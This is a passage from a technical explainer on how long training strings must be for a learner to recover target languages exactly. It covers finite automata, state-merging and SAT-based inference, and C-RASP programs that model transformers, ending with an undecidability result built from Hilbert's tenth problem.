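We can also see this without the theorem. We choose a shortest string leading to each of the target's $c$ states and call these the access strings. Their rows all differ, so any automaton that fits the table must send them to $c$ different states, and an automaton with at most $c$ states has no others. The row of each one-symbol extension $ua$ matches the row of only one access string, so each transition can lead to only one state. The labels of the access strings determine which states accept. The automaton is therefore the target, perhaps with different state names.

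This version of the argument gives a separate cut-off for each target. If every state can be reached in at most $d$ symbols and every pair of states can be separated by a suffix of length at most $s$, the rule is right for every cut-off of at least $d+1+s$.

### Why the bound is exact

For some targets nothing shorter will do. Compare the language "length leaves remainder $c-2$ when divided by $c$" with the language "length exactly $c-2$". Both need $c$ states. For $c=4$, their automata look like this, with the same transition on 0 and on 1:

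| State | Accepting? | Next state, "remainder 2 when divided by 4" | Next state, "exactly 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | no | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | no | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | yes | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | no | 0 | 3 |

Up to length 5, both languages contain only the strings of length 2. The remainder language also contains the strings of length 6, which is $2c-2$, but the other language does not.

The two automata differ only in the transition out of the last state. A string that distinguishes them needs $c-1$ symbols to reach that state, one for the transition itself, and $c-2$ for a suffix that separates the start state from a state that rejects forever. The total matches the upper bound, so $\ell(c) = 2c-2$. At cut-off $2c-3$, both automata fit the data and no automaton with fewer than $c$ states does, so they tie as the simplest and the rule can select either.

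### The number of strings

There are $2^{2c-1}-1$ binary strings of length at most $2c-2$, and this number roughly quadruples with each extra state.

| States $c$ | Cut-off $2c-2$ | Training strings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 511 |
| 10 | 18 | 524,287 |
| 15 | 28 | 536,870,911 |
| 20 | 38 | about $5.5 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 64 | 126 | about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ |

Nearly all of these labels are redundant. Lang, Pearlmutter and Price (1998) estimate in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* that there are $2^n n^{2n}/(n-1)!$ automata with $n$ states over two symbols. For ten states this is about $2.8 \times 10^{17}$, so 58 yes-or-no labels could in principle distinguish them all.

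The direct argument above gets fairly close to this with real strings, because it uses only a small part of the table. A ten-state target has ten access strings and eleven further one-symbol extensions. The data must separate 45 pairs of access strings, and 99 pairs of an extension and an access string that lead to different states. Each pair takes two labelled strings. Adding the labels of the ten access strings gives at most 298 strings, and for $c$ states the count is $3c^2-2$. However, choosing these strings requires knowing the target, and the learner needs the other half a million only because it has no information about which ones matter.

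### Typical automata need much less

The automata that need the full $2c-2$ symbols are long chains, in which some states are far from the start. If each transition leads to a state chosen at random, the states are much closer together. Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin proved in their 1973 book *Finite Automata* that, with high probability, the longest of the shortest routes between states grows only logarithmically with the number of states $n$. Addario-Berry, Balle and Perarnau (2015), in *Diameter and Stationary Distribution of Random r-out Digraphs*, found the exact constant, which for two symbols makes this distance about $1.77 \log_2 n$ steps when $n$ is large. For a thousand states, that is about 18 steps, compared with 999 in the worst case.

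The separating suffixes are shorter still. Berstel and colleagues report that Moore's algorithm takes time of order $n \log\log n$ on average over all automata with $n$ states. Each round takes time proportional to $n$, so the average number of rounds is of order $\log\log n$, and so is the length of suffix needed. The cut-off $d+1+s$ for a typical target therefore grows like $\log n$, and the number of training strings grows like a modest power of $n$ instead of exponentially.

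Lang and colleagues based their competition on this. They drew random targets with about 64, 128, 256 or 512 states, flipped a coin to decide whether each state accepts, and kept only targets whose farthest state was exactly $2\log_2 n - 2$ steps from the start. Strings were at most $2\log_2 n + 3$ symbols long. For 64 states, that limit is 15 symbols, which allows 65,535 strings. The worst-case bound would require strings of up to 126 symbols.

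Even this smaller set need not be complete. Lang (1992) had already found experimentally, in *Random DFA's Can Be Approximately Learned from Sparse Uniform Examples*, that a learner can get most labels right from a sparse random subset when the target and the training strings are both chosen at random. Parekh and Honavar (2001) note in *Learning DFA from Simple Examples* that these experiments did not recover the exact target even in the average case. The competition also accepted approximate answers, counting a problem as solved at 99% accuracy on unseen strings from the same range of lengths as the training strings. This test is weaker than length generalisation, because an automaton can pass it and still mislabel many longer strings.

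Random automata may also be a poor guide to the targets people care about. The language of strings whose length leaves remainder $c-2$ when divided by $c$ is about as orderly as a language can be, yet learning it requires the longest training strings of all.

### Finding the smallest automaton when no string is missing

The minimum-complexity interpolator, as defined, tries all automata in order of size, which is infeasible beyond a few states. When the data is complete, an algorithm by Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin is much faster, finding the smallest automaton in time polynomial in the size of the data set. One version goes as follows.

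Say that two strings $u$ and $v$ clash if the data contain $uw$ and $vw$ with different labels for some suffix $w$. The learner keeps a list of representatives, one for each state found so far, starting with $\varepsilon$. It goes through the one-symbol extensions of the representatives in order of length. If an extension clashes with every representative, the learner adds it to the list as a new state. Otherwise, it adds a transition to the first representative that does not clash with the extension.

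No automaton that fits the data can send two clashing strings to the same state. All the representatives clash with each other, so every automaton that fits has at least as many states as there are representatives, and the learner's automaton is as small as possible.

The automaton also fits the training data. As it reads a training string, it moves from one representative to another, none of them longer than the part it has read. At each step, the representative and the part read so far have the same labels after every continuation that keeps the part read so far within the cut-off. This stays true from step to step because agreement is transitive when the data have no gaps. That is, if the labels after $u$ match those after $v$, and those after $v$ match those after $w$, then those after $u$ match those after $w$.

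For ten states and 524,287 strings, the learner compares each of at most 20 extensions with at most 10 representatives. This requires at most about a hundred million look-ups, which take an ordinary computer seconds or minutes. For a 64-state target, the difficulty is collecting $10^{38}$ labels rather than searching through them.

### Missing strings make the search hard

Suppose now that 000 has label 1, 100 has label 0, and the data contain no string that begins with 01. Then 00 and 10 clash, but 01 clashes with neither. The learner has to decide whether 01 leads to the same state as 00, the same state as 10, or a third state, and each decision restricts later ones. The task resembles colouring a map with as few colours as possible, where clashing strings need different colours. In addition, if two strings have the same colour, adding the same symbol to both must give strings that also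 share a colour.

Gold and Angluin each proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton for an arbitrary finite sample is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would make every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time solvable in polynomial time too, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (2022) gives a new proof for alphabets of two symbols, a case that earlier papers had often stated. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String*, show that the problem is NP-complete even when every example is a prefix of one string.

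Finding even a nearly smallest automaton is hard in general. Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an automaton whose size is within any fixed polynomial of the smallest. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014) strengthens this result. Given $n$ labelled strings and any small constant $\epsilon > 0$, it is NP-hard to distinguish the case where some automaton with about $n^{\epsilon}$ states fits them from the case where every automaton that fits has at least $n^{1-\epsilon}$ states. An automaton that simply stores the examples is not much bigger than $n^{1-\epsilon}$ states.

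The strings in this last result have length of order $\log n$, so the number of strings up to that length is polynomial in $n$. Given the missing labels, the algorithm for complete data would find the smallest automaton in polynomial time, so the problem is hard because labels are missing rather than because the strings are long. Chen and colleagues cite Pitt and Warmuth's theorem as a limitation of the minimum-complexity interpolator, but it doesn't apply to their set-up, in which the learner sees every string up to the cut-off.

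### State merging

A practical learner can look for a reasonably small automaton instead of the smallest one. The best-known method for this is RPNI, short for "regular positive and negative inference", which Oncina and García published in 1992. It starts with an automaton that accepts only the positive examples, then merges states as long as the automaton still rejects every negative example.

Parekh and Honavar work through a small case. With 0 and 1 in place of their letters, the accepted examples are 1, 00 and 0000, and the rejected ones are $\varepsilon$, 0, 000 and 100. RPNI builds a prefix tree, which has one state for each beginning of an accepted example: $\varepsilon$, 0, 1, 00, 000 and 0000. Any transition that is missing from the tree counts as a rejection. RPNI then takes the states in order and tries to merge each with an earlier one:

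- Merging 0 with $\varepsilon$ creates a loop that accepts the string 0, a rejected example, so RPNI undoes it.
- Merging 00 with 1 fails because the automaton would then accept 100.
- Merging 000 with 0 works. It forces RPNI to merge 0000 with 00 as well, since a state can have only one next state per symbol.

All other merges fail. The final automaton accepts the string 1 and every string made of a positive even number of 0s, which is the target language. It has five states, counting the failure state, so complete data would have consisted of 511 strings, whereas RPNI needed seven.

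These seven strings are a characteristic sample, meaning that RPNI returns the target for this sample and for any correctly labelled sample that contains it. Parekh and Honavar show that every automaton with $N$ states has a characteristic sample for RPNI of order $N^2$ strings, none longer than $2N-1$. RPNI's polynomial running time is consistent with the hardness results because those results concern arbitrary samples. Someone who knows the target can write down a characteristic sample, but a user who doesn't know it cannot tell whether the available strings include one.

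*Inferring Symbolic Automata* (2021) describes another class of languages, in which every language has a characteristic sample of at most two strings, but no algorithm can construct one for every language in the class, even when it is given the target language.

A characteristic sample for one algorithm may also be too small for another. The minimum-complexity interpolator fails on the same seven strings. It does not treat missing transitions as rejections, so it can avoid the failure state by sending the string 10 back to the start. The resulting automaton fits all seven labels with four states, but the target needs five. By the count given earlier, $3c^2-2 = 73$ well-chosen strings would be enough for the interpolator to succeed.

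RPNI always outputs an automaton that fits the data, so it is an interpolator. *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) notes that this automaton is often small in practice but not necessarily the smallest that fits. The guarantee for the minimum-complexity interpolator requires an output no more complex than the target. When RPNI's sample is not characteristic, its output may be larger than the target, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

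With sparse data, most merges are guesses. Lang and colleagues explain that one wrong merge imposes false constraints on all later ones, so errors compound and the early merges matter most. Rodney Price, one of the competition's two winners, therefore had the program always make the merge with the most evidence, measured by how many labels agree when the states are merged. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) still describes this method, evidence-driven state merging, as the state of the art for learning automata from a fixed set of examples.

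After the competition, Lang and colleagues compared it with Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm on 100 new random targets for each problem size. The median error rates for targets with about 512 states were:

| Training strings (of 4,194,303) | Trakhtenbrot–Barzdin | Evidence-driven merging |
|---|---|---|
| 115,000 | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| 87,500 | 8% | 0.01% |
| 60,000 | 45% | 0.04% |
| 32,500 | 50% | 50% |

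With 32,500 strings, both methods do no better than guessing. The counting argument gives a minimum of 5,862 labels for 512 states, so the data may well have determined the target, or nearly so, even though neither method could find it. Hugues Juillé, the other winner, solved the 64-state problem at the sparsest setting by adding a search over the first few merges. The three larger problems at that setting were still unsolved when the competition ended.

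### Exact search

To find the smallest automaton, one can use a SAT solver, a program that searches for values of true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. Heule and Verwer introduced the standard translation of the problem into such a formula in 2010, and *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (2016) describes it. The translation starts with a fixed number of states $C$ and a prefix tree of all the examples, accepted and rejected. The variables record which of the $C$ states each node of the tree belongs to. The formula requires that every node has a state, that no accepted example ends in the same state as a rejected one, and that nodes with the same state have the same next state on each symbol. For a tree with $|V|$ nodes, the formula has on the order of $C^2|V|$ clauses.

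If the solver finds a solution, one can read the automaton off it. If it proves that none exists, one raises $C$ by one and tries again. The search can start with $C$ equal to the size of any set of nodes that all clash with each other, since each needs its own state. The first $C$ with a solution is the minimum number of states, so this method finds the minimum-complexity interpolator exactly, though slowly.

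The sizes within reach are small. Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe (2024), in *DFAMiner*, generated 100 random problems for each number of states $N$, each with $50N$ labelled binary strings, and gave each solver 20 minutes per problem. Their own tool did best:

| States | Training strings | Problems solved in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 600 | 100% |
| 13 | 650 | 99% |
| 14 | 700 | 76% |
| 15 | 750 | 37% |
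| 16 | 800 | 4% |

The mean time rose from 18 seconds at ten states to 144 seconds at twelve, nearly tripling with each added state. The older tool DFA-Inductor solved 74% of the problems at thirteen states and 19% at fourteen. Dell'Erba and colleagues outperformed it by shrinking the prefix tree before passing it to the solver, merging nodes that have identical labelled continuations. This makes the tree about three times smaller on random strings. The reduction can be much larger on highly structured examples. In one set of strings over six symbols, the tree shrank from 20,689,546 nodes to 2,533.

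A better solver would not make up for missing data, since the smallest automaton that fits 750 strings may still not be the target.

For larger problems, users combine greedy state merging with a solver. *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013) reports that Heule and Verwer's formula can exceed 100 million clauses, too many for a solver, so they first merge some states greedily to shrink the problem. The solver then finds the smallest automaton compatible with those merges, which may not be the smallest overall if one of the merges was wrong.

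Another way to reach larger targets is to change what counts as simple. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) describes a search for several small automata that together accept a string only if every one of them accepts it. For example, a single automaton needs fifteen states to recognise strings whose length is divisible by 15, but two automata that check divisibility by 3 and by 5 need three and five states, or eight in total.

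## How long must training strings be for simple counting programs?

Finite automata cannot count without limit, so none recognises majority, the language of strings with more 1s than 0s. A program that can count recognises it easily. In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) designed the programming language C-RASP for such counting. Chen and colleagues use C-RASP to work out how long training strings must be when a transformer could compute the target.

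### C-RASP

A C-RASP program is a list of operations. Each operation computes a value at every position of the input and may use the results of earlier operations. Some operations produce truth values. They test which symbol stands at the position, combine earlier truth values with "not" and "and", or compare two numbers. Others produce whole numbers by adding, subtracting, taking the smaller or larger of two numbers, or choosing between two numbers according to a truth value. The most important operation is the prefix count,

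$$C(i) := \#[j \le i]\; P(j),$$

which is the number of positions up to and including $i$ at which $P$ is true. As *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes, this is the only operation that uses information from other positions. The last operation must produce a truth value, and the program accepts a string if this value is true at the last position.

Majority takes two counts and a comparison. On the string 01101, the program computes:

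| Operation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_1(i)$: number of 1s so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| $C_0(i)$: number of 0s so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $M(i)$: is $C_0(i) < C_1(i)$? | no | no | yes | no | yes |

The last entry is "yes", so the program accepts 01101. The bottom row also gives the label of every shorter prefix. For example, the program accepts 011 and rejects 0110.

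The depth of a program is the largest number of prefix counts nested inside one another. Majority has depth 1. Checking for balanced brackets, with 1 as opening and 0 as closing, takes depth 2. The program marks each position where closing brackets so far outnumber opening ones, then counts the marks. It accepts if there are no marks and the total numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal.

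C-RASP is not simply more or less powerful than automata and grammars. Yang and Chiang give a C-RASP program for the set of strings made of some number of a's, then as many b's, then as many c's, which no context-free grammar can generate. But they suspect that no C-RASP program recognises the set of strings that contain two a's in a row, which a finite automaton can recognise with three states.

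### Why it stands in for transformers

Attention in a transformer gives each position a weighted average of values at earlier positions. If the weights are equal and the values are 1 where $P$ is true and 0 elsewhere, the average over the first $i$ positions is $C(i)/i$, the prefix count divided by the prefix length. Yang and Chiang use this to turn every C-RASP program into a transformer with at most one layer per level of depth.

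*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention recognise exactly the C-RASP languages. The match also preserves depth. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) states this in simplified form, with programs of depth $k$ corresponding to transformers of depth $k$. Chen and colleagues add that C-RASP and a related language have predicted fairly well which tasks trained transformers can learn in a way that generalises to longer inputs.

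The match is looser for size. A program with $q$ variables fits in a transformer of width $2q$ plus a constant, so short programs give narrow transformers. But some tasks have no short program. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* describes a retrieval task where any C-RASP program must grow exponentially with a parameter $m$, and $2^m$ prefix counts are enough. The same kind of bound holds for transformers that attend equally to all earlier positions, but not necessarily for those that can focus on a few.

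### One layer

Chen and colleagues start with programs that make a single comparison. Let $n$ be the length of the string $x$ and $m$ its number of 1s. Each program has three whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $d$, with $a > 0$, and computes

$$f(x) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad a\,m - b\,n - d > 0,$$

and 0 otherwise. Its complexity $T$ is the largest of $|a|$, $|b|$ and $|d|$. Majority is the program $2m - n > 0$, with complexity 2.

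The order of the symbols doesn't matter, so we can draw each string as a point $(n, m)$ on a grid, with $0 \le m \le n$. The program accepts the points above the line $m = (bn + d)/a$, which has slope $b/a$. Two programs describe different languages exactly when some grid point lies above one line but not the other. By the optimality theorem, the minimum-complexity interpolator needs a cut-off equal to the length at which such a point first appears for the pair of programs hardest to tell apart.

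Suppose the two slopes differ. They are fractions with denominators of at most $T$, so they cannot be arbitrarily close:

$$\left|\frac{b}{a} - \frac{b'}{a'}\right| = \frac{|ba' - b'a|}{aa'} \ge \frac{1}{aa'} \ge \frac{1}{T^2}.$$

The offsets $d$ and $d'$ can make the lines cross, but past the crossing they move apart by at least $1/T^2$ per symbol. Chen and colleagues calculate that by length

$$aa'\left(2\max\left(\frac{|d|}{a}, \frac{|d'|}{a'}\right) + 1\right) \le 3T^2$$

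the lines are at least 1 apart, so there must be a whole number $m$ between them. If at least one slope is strictly between 0 and 1, they can find such a point with $0 \le m \le n$, which corresponds to an actual string. All other cases, including parallel lines, need only a length proportional to $T$. The cut-off is therefore $O(T^2)$, meaning at most a constant times $T^2$.

For a pair of nearly identical programs, take $T = 10$ and compare

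$$10m - 9n > 10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 9m - 8n > 10.$$

If a string has $k$ zeros, then $m = n - k$, and the two conditions become $n > 10k + 10$ and $n > 9k + 10$. With no zeros, both programs accept from length 11 onwards. With one zero, the program on the left accepts from length 21 and the other from length 20. So they agree on all 1,048,575 strings of up to 19 symbols, and first disagree on strings of nineteen 1s and one 0. They are the only programs of complexity 10 or less that fit the data up to length 19, so they tie under the rule until the cut-off reaches 20.

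For this pair, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a length of 290, although 20 is enough. The quadratic bound is generally larger than necessary because a grid point can separate two lines long before they are one unit apart. If a program's slope is strictly between 0 and 1, we can divide $a$, $b$ and $d$ by any common factor of $a$ and $b$, rounding $d$ down. The points the program only just rejects then satisfy $am - bn = d$, and those it only just accepts satisfy $am - bn = d + 1$, so they form two parallel rows $1/a$ apart vertically. Beyond length $T$, each row has a point for a string at every $a$-th length.

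A rival line that gives the same labels must pass between the two rows. Its slope differs from theirs by at least $1/(aa')$, so it can stay between them for at most $a'$ symbols. Reaching a point in each row takes at most $T + a$ symbols. The rival leaves the gap within $a'$ more, and the next point, which it mislabels, comes within another $a$. The total is at most $4T$, and this bound also covers the remaining cases.

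The training data must include strings of at least $T$ symbols, because the languages "at least $T$ 1s" and "at least $T+1$ 1s" both have programs of complexity at most $T$, and no shorter string distinguishes them. The length complexity of the one-layer class therefore lies between $T$ and $4T$.

Whether this length is large depends on how one measures the program. The number $T$ takes about $\log_2 T$ bits to write down, so the cut-off is exponential in the length of the description. For example, a program for "at least a million 1s" needs twenty bits for its threshold but training strings of about a million symbols. Yang and colleagues measure programs in bits, and they point out that a polynomial bound in $T$ is therefore compatible with their exponential lower bound for programs of depth 1.

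### Two layers

A two-layer program counts the results of other counts. In the class that Chen and colleagues study, the first layer has $K$ conditions, called heads. Head $i$ is on at position $j$ if the proportion of 1s among the first $j$ symbols is greater than a fixed fraction $s_i = b_i/a_i$. Let $B_i$ be the fraction of positions at which head $i$ is on. The second layer accepts the string if

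$$\lambda_1 B_1 + \lambda_2 B_2 + \dots + \lambda_K B_K > z.$$

All the parameters $a_i$, $b_i$, $\lambda_i$ and $z$ are whole numbers of absolute value at most $T$.

With one head, $s_1 = 1/2$, $\lambda_1 = 2$ and $z = 1$, the program accepts a string when more than half of its prefixes have a majority of 1s. It rejects 01101, because the table above has only two "yes" entries out of five. But it accepts 11000, whose first three prefixes have a majority of 1s, even though the whole string does not. The order of the symbols matters here, unlike in the one-layer class.

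In this class, the slopes $s_i$ must all be different and lie strictly between 0 and 1, and $K$ may be at most $T^2$. It must also be true that $z > 0$ and $\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_K > z$, so every program rejects strings of only 0s and accepts non-empty strings of only 1s. The most important restriction is that neither layer has a constant offset like the $d$ of the one-layer class.

This leaves out some simple languages. Yang and colleagues prove that no program in the class recognises balanced brackets with a fixed limit on nesting depth. To enforce a limit of 4, for example, a program must check that opening brackets never outnumber closing ones by more than 4. Heads without offsets compare only proportions, and an excess of 5 is almost the same proportion of a long string as an excess of 4. A short two-layer program with offsets can enforce the limit, but Yang and colleagues also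 show that there is no computable bound on training length for two-layer programs with offsets.

For the restricted class, Chen and colleagues prove that a cut-off of $T^{O(K)}$ is enough, where $O(K)$ means at most a constant times $K$. They define a program's complexity as $T^K$, so the cut-off is polynomial in the complexity. Describing a program takes roughly $K \log T$ bits, so the cut-off is again exponential in the description's length. The constant in the exponent greatly affects the size of the cut-off. With $T = 10$ and $K = 3$, for example, $T^K$ is a thousand and $T^{3K}$ is a billion.

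### Strings as paths

The proof takes two programs that disagree on some string, perhaps a very long one, and constructs a short string on which they also disagree. It first draws a string as a path from the origin. Each symbol moves the path one step to the right, and a 1 also moves it one step up. Every head of the two programs becomes a line through the origin with slope $s_i$, and $B_i$ is the fraction of steps that end above that line. There are $k \le 2K$ different lines.

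Both programs decide whether to accept a string using only its list of fractions $(B_1, \dots, B_k)$, which we can treat as a point in $k$-dimensional space. Each program divides this space in two with a flat boundary. The programs disagree at every point on the accepting side of one boundary and the rejecting side of the other. We therefore need to know which points paths can reach, and how long a path must be to reach a point where the programs disagree.

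Since all the lines pass through the origin, shrinking a path does not change the fraction of it that lies above each line. Chen and colleagues can therefore shrink every path to length 1 and study smooth curves instead of staircases. This would fail if the lines had offsets, because an offset that matters for a short string is negligible for a long one.

The string on which the programs are known to disagree may lie on one of the boundaries, where the slightest change could remove the disagreement. Chen and colleagues prove a lemma showing that, in that case, there is also a curve whose fractions lie strictly on opposite sides of the two boundaries. They need the conditions on $z$ and the $\lambda_i$ for this lemma.

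### Which fractions a path can reach

Not every combination is possible, because a path takes time to get from one line to another. Suppose that after length $t$ the path is on a line of slope $s$ and has to come down to a line of smaller slope $s'$. The quickest way is to read only 0s, so that the height stays at $st$ while the lower line rises to meet it. This takes a further length $q$ with

$$st = s'(t + q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)t.$$

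The longer the path already is, the longer the crossing takes.

Take two lines with slopes $2/3$ and $1/3$. No long string can spend close to half its length above the upper line, a tenth between the lines and four tenths below the lower one. If it starts above the upper line and stays there for half its length, it needs at least another half to reach the lower line, but only a tenth is available. If it starts below the lower line and stays there for four tenths of its length, it needs at least another four tenths to reach the upper line, which is also too much. Crossing back and forth does not help.

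A path may cross the lines many times in a complicated order, but the fractions depend only on its total length in each sector between neighbouring lines. Consider a part of the path that begins on the top line and ends on the bottom one, perhaps after many detours. Chen and colleagues rearrange it to pass through each sector once, from top to bottom, with the same total length in each. This is always possible because each crossing in the new order begins no later than the last such crossing in the original path, and so needs no more length.

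They then cut an arbitrary path into sweeps of this kind, alternately downwards and upwards, each covering fewer lines than the one before. This leaves only $2^{k-1}$ patterns. Within one pattern, the only constraints are that the lengths add up to 1 and that each crossing is long enough, and these are all linear. The fractions a pattern can reach therefore form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the fractions any path can reach form a union of finitely many polytopes.

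With two lines there are two patterns, one sweep down and one sweep up, and each polytope is a triangle. The coordinates are the fractions above the upper line and above the lower line. For slopes $2/3$ and $1/3$, the downward sweep's triangle has corners $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(\tfrac12, 1)$, and the upward sweep's has corners $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0, \tfrac12)$. The impossible string from earlier would be at $(0.5, 0.6)$, outside both triangles.

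### From a region to a string

Within one pattern, the combinations of lengths for which the two programs disagree also form a polytope, because each program adds one more linear condition. A string can only approximate a smooth curve, with an error that shrinks as $1/n$. If the polytope were extremely thin, only extremely long strings would fall inside it.

Chen and colleagues rule this out by examining the polytope's corners. Each corner solves a system of linear equations with whole-number coefficients of limited size. Its coordinates are therefore fractions with limited denominators, so a corner that is not on a given face cannot be arbitrarily close to it. As a result, the average of all the corners keeps some distance from every face. They then move from this average to a nearby point with a small common denominator, and build a string whose fractions are close enough to stay inside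 the polytope.

For example, suppose two programs each have one head with slope $1/2$, and one accepts if $2B > 1$ while the other accepts if $5B > 3$. They disagree when $B$ is above $1/2$ and at most $3/5$. These two values are the "corners", and their average is $11/20$. The string of six 1s followed by fourteen 0s has a majority of 1s in exactly 11 of its 20 prefixes, so $B = 11/20$ and the string distinguishes the programs. The shorter string 11000 also distinguishes them, since it has $B = 3/5$.

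The guaranteed distance to the faces shrinks exponentially with the number of pieces in the path, so the final bound depends on how many pieces a pattern can have. A pattern with many sweeps can have up to about $k^2$ pieces, which would give a cut-off of $T^{O(K^2)}$. Chen and colleagues reduce this to $T^{O(K)}$ by showing that one or two sweeps are always enough to find a disagreement, which limits the number of pieces to about $2k$.

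### What remains open

Chen and colleagues have no lower bound matching $T^{O(K)}$. They guess that some pairs of programs require strings of length around $T^K$, as long as $K$ is at most of order $\log T$. If the guess is wrong, the rule may succeed with much shorter strings than the theorem requires, as it does in the one-layer class.

Chen and colleagues also do not know whether the method extends to three layers. The path argument relies on first-layer heads that correspond to fixed straight lines, but a third layer would count conditions that depend on the path's history. The theorems cover only learners that end up correct on strings of every length. They leave open how to define partial length generalisation, which would not require this.

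## Is there a computable bound for transformers in general?

Chen and colleagues proved their bounds for one restricted class of one-layer C-RASP programs and one restricted class of two-layer programs, and left the rest of the language open. In 2026 Yang and colleagues showed that there is no computable bound on the training length for C-RASP as a whole, or even for depth-two programs alone. Two-layer transformers have no computable bound either, because they can carry out all of these depth-two programs.

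A computable bound exists only if some program can decide whether two C-RASP programs describe the same language, because of the link with language equivalence. Yang and colleagues prove that no program can decide even the special case of whether a C-RASP program accepts any string at all, which amounts to comparing it with a program that rejects everything. A program that could do so could also decide whether an arbitrary equation has a solution in whole numbers, which is impossible.

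### Writing an equation as a string

Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900, is to find a procedure that determines whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such procedure exists. For any such equation, Yang and colleagues build a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if and only if the equation has a solution.

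They first break the equation into small ones of the forms $x = c$, $x + y = z$ and $x \cdot y = z$, where $c$ is a constant and the variables stand for 0, 1, 2 and so on. If a variable occurs twice in a small equation, as in $x \cdot x = z$, they replace one occurrence with a new variable and add equations that make the two variables equal.

Each variable then becomes a symbol of the alphabet, and its value is the number of times the symbol occurs. The string $xx$ represents $x = 2$, and a program can check it by counting the $x$'s and confirming that no other symbol occurs. For $x + y = z$, the program checks that the number of $x$'s plus the number of $y$'s equals the number of $z$'s. The order of the symbols doesn't matter.

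Multiplication is harder, because C-RASP can add counts and multiply them by constants but cannot multiply one count by another. Yang and colleagues use the order of the symbols instead. They represent $x \cdot y = z$ by strings of the form

$$x^n\,(z^n\, y\, {z'}^n\, y')^m,$$

where $z'$ and $y'$ are marked copies that do not stand for variables. Such a string has $n$ copies of $x$ followed by $m$ identical blocks. Each block contributes one $y$ and $n$ copies of $z$, so there are $m$ copies of $y$ and $nm$ copies of $z$ in total.

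The program must verify that every block contains as many $z$'s as there are $x$'s. A prefix count never resets, so by the third block it has reached $3n$ and no longer matches the number of $x$'s. The marked copies solve this by cancelling the earlier blocks. The program checks that:

- at every position, the number of $y$'s so far equals the number of $y'$'s or exceeds it by one, so the two symbols alternate;
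- every $x$ comes before the first $y$ and the first $z$;
- $z$ occurs only where the numbers of $y$'s and $y'$'s are equal, and $z'$ only where there is one more $y$;
- at every $y$, the number of $z$'s minus the number of $z'$'s equals the number of $x$'s;
- at every $y'$, the numbers of $z$'s and $z'$'s are equal;
- at the end of the string, the numbers of $y$'s and $y'$'s are equal, and so are those of $z$'s and $z'$'s.

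Yang and colleagues' printed formulas omit the final check on $z$ and $z'$. Without it, the program would also accept $xz$, which represents $1 \cdot 0 = 1$. The check is easy to add, and the theorem still holds.

To check that a condition holds at every position, the program counts the positions that violate it and requires this count to be 0. The conditions themselves compare counts, so the program has depth two.

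### Two times three

For $2 \cdot 3 = 6$, the string is $xx$ followed by three copies of $zzyz'z'y'$, or 20 symbols in all. The main checks take place at each $y$ and each $y'$:

| Checkpoint | $x$'s so far | $z$'s so far | $z'$'s so far | Required | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $y$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | difference of 2 | yes |
| First $y'$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | equal | yes |
| Second $y$ | 2 | 4 | 2 | difference of 2 | yes |
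| Second $y'$ | 2 | 4 | 4 | equal | yes |
| Third $y$ | 2 | 6 | 4 | difference of 2 | yes |
| Third $y'$ | 2 | 6 | 6 | equal | yes |

If the second block had three $z$'s, there would be five $z$'s by the second $y$. The difference would then be 3, so the program would reject the string. Any accepted string with two $x$'s and three $y$'s therefore has exactly six $z$'s.

To solve several equations at once, Yang and colleagues write their strings one after another with a separator between them. For the system $x = 2$, $y = 3$, $z = 6$ and $x \cdot y = z$, with a slash as the separator, the result is

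xx / yyy / zzzzzz / xxzzyz'z'y'zzyz'z'y'zzyz'z'y'

This string has 34 symbols. The program counts the separators so far to determine which equation a position belongs to and which conditions to apply there. It also checks that each variable has the same count in every section where it appears. If the third equation were $z = 7$, that section would need seven $z$'s but the last section would need six, so the program would accept no string.

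Restricting counts to one section adds a level of nesting. Yang and colleagues remove it with a general method that turns any C-RASP program into one of depth two that accepts at least one string exactly when the original does. The new program reads strings with extra marks that show, at each position, whether an inner condition of the original program holds. It only has to check that the marks are correct, which it can do at depth two however deep the original was.

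### How long the strings become

A short equation can have a very large smallest solution. The smallest solution of $x^2 = 61y^2 + 1$ with $y \ge 1$ is $x = 1{,}766{,}319{,}049$ and $y = 226{,}153{,}980$. The string must contain one symbol for each unit of $x^2$, so the shortest string that the program accepts has more than $3 \times 10^{18}$ symbols. If all the training strings are shorter than this, they all have the label 0, and the minimum-complexity interpolator returns the empty language.

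No computable function of an equation's size bounds its smallest solution in general. If one did, we could decide whether any equation has a solution by trying all values up to the bound. This holds even with a fixed alphabet, because there can be a single equation with one adjustable constant for which no program can determine which values of the constant give a solution. With such an equation, only one number in the C-RASP program changes.

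As with context-free grammars, the rule still succeeds eventually on each of these targets, but no program can calculate a sufficient cut-off from the target's size.

### Which transformers this covers

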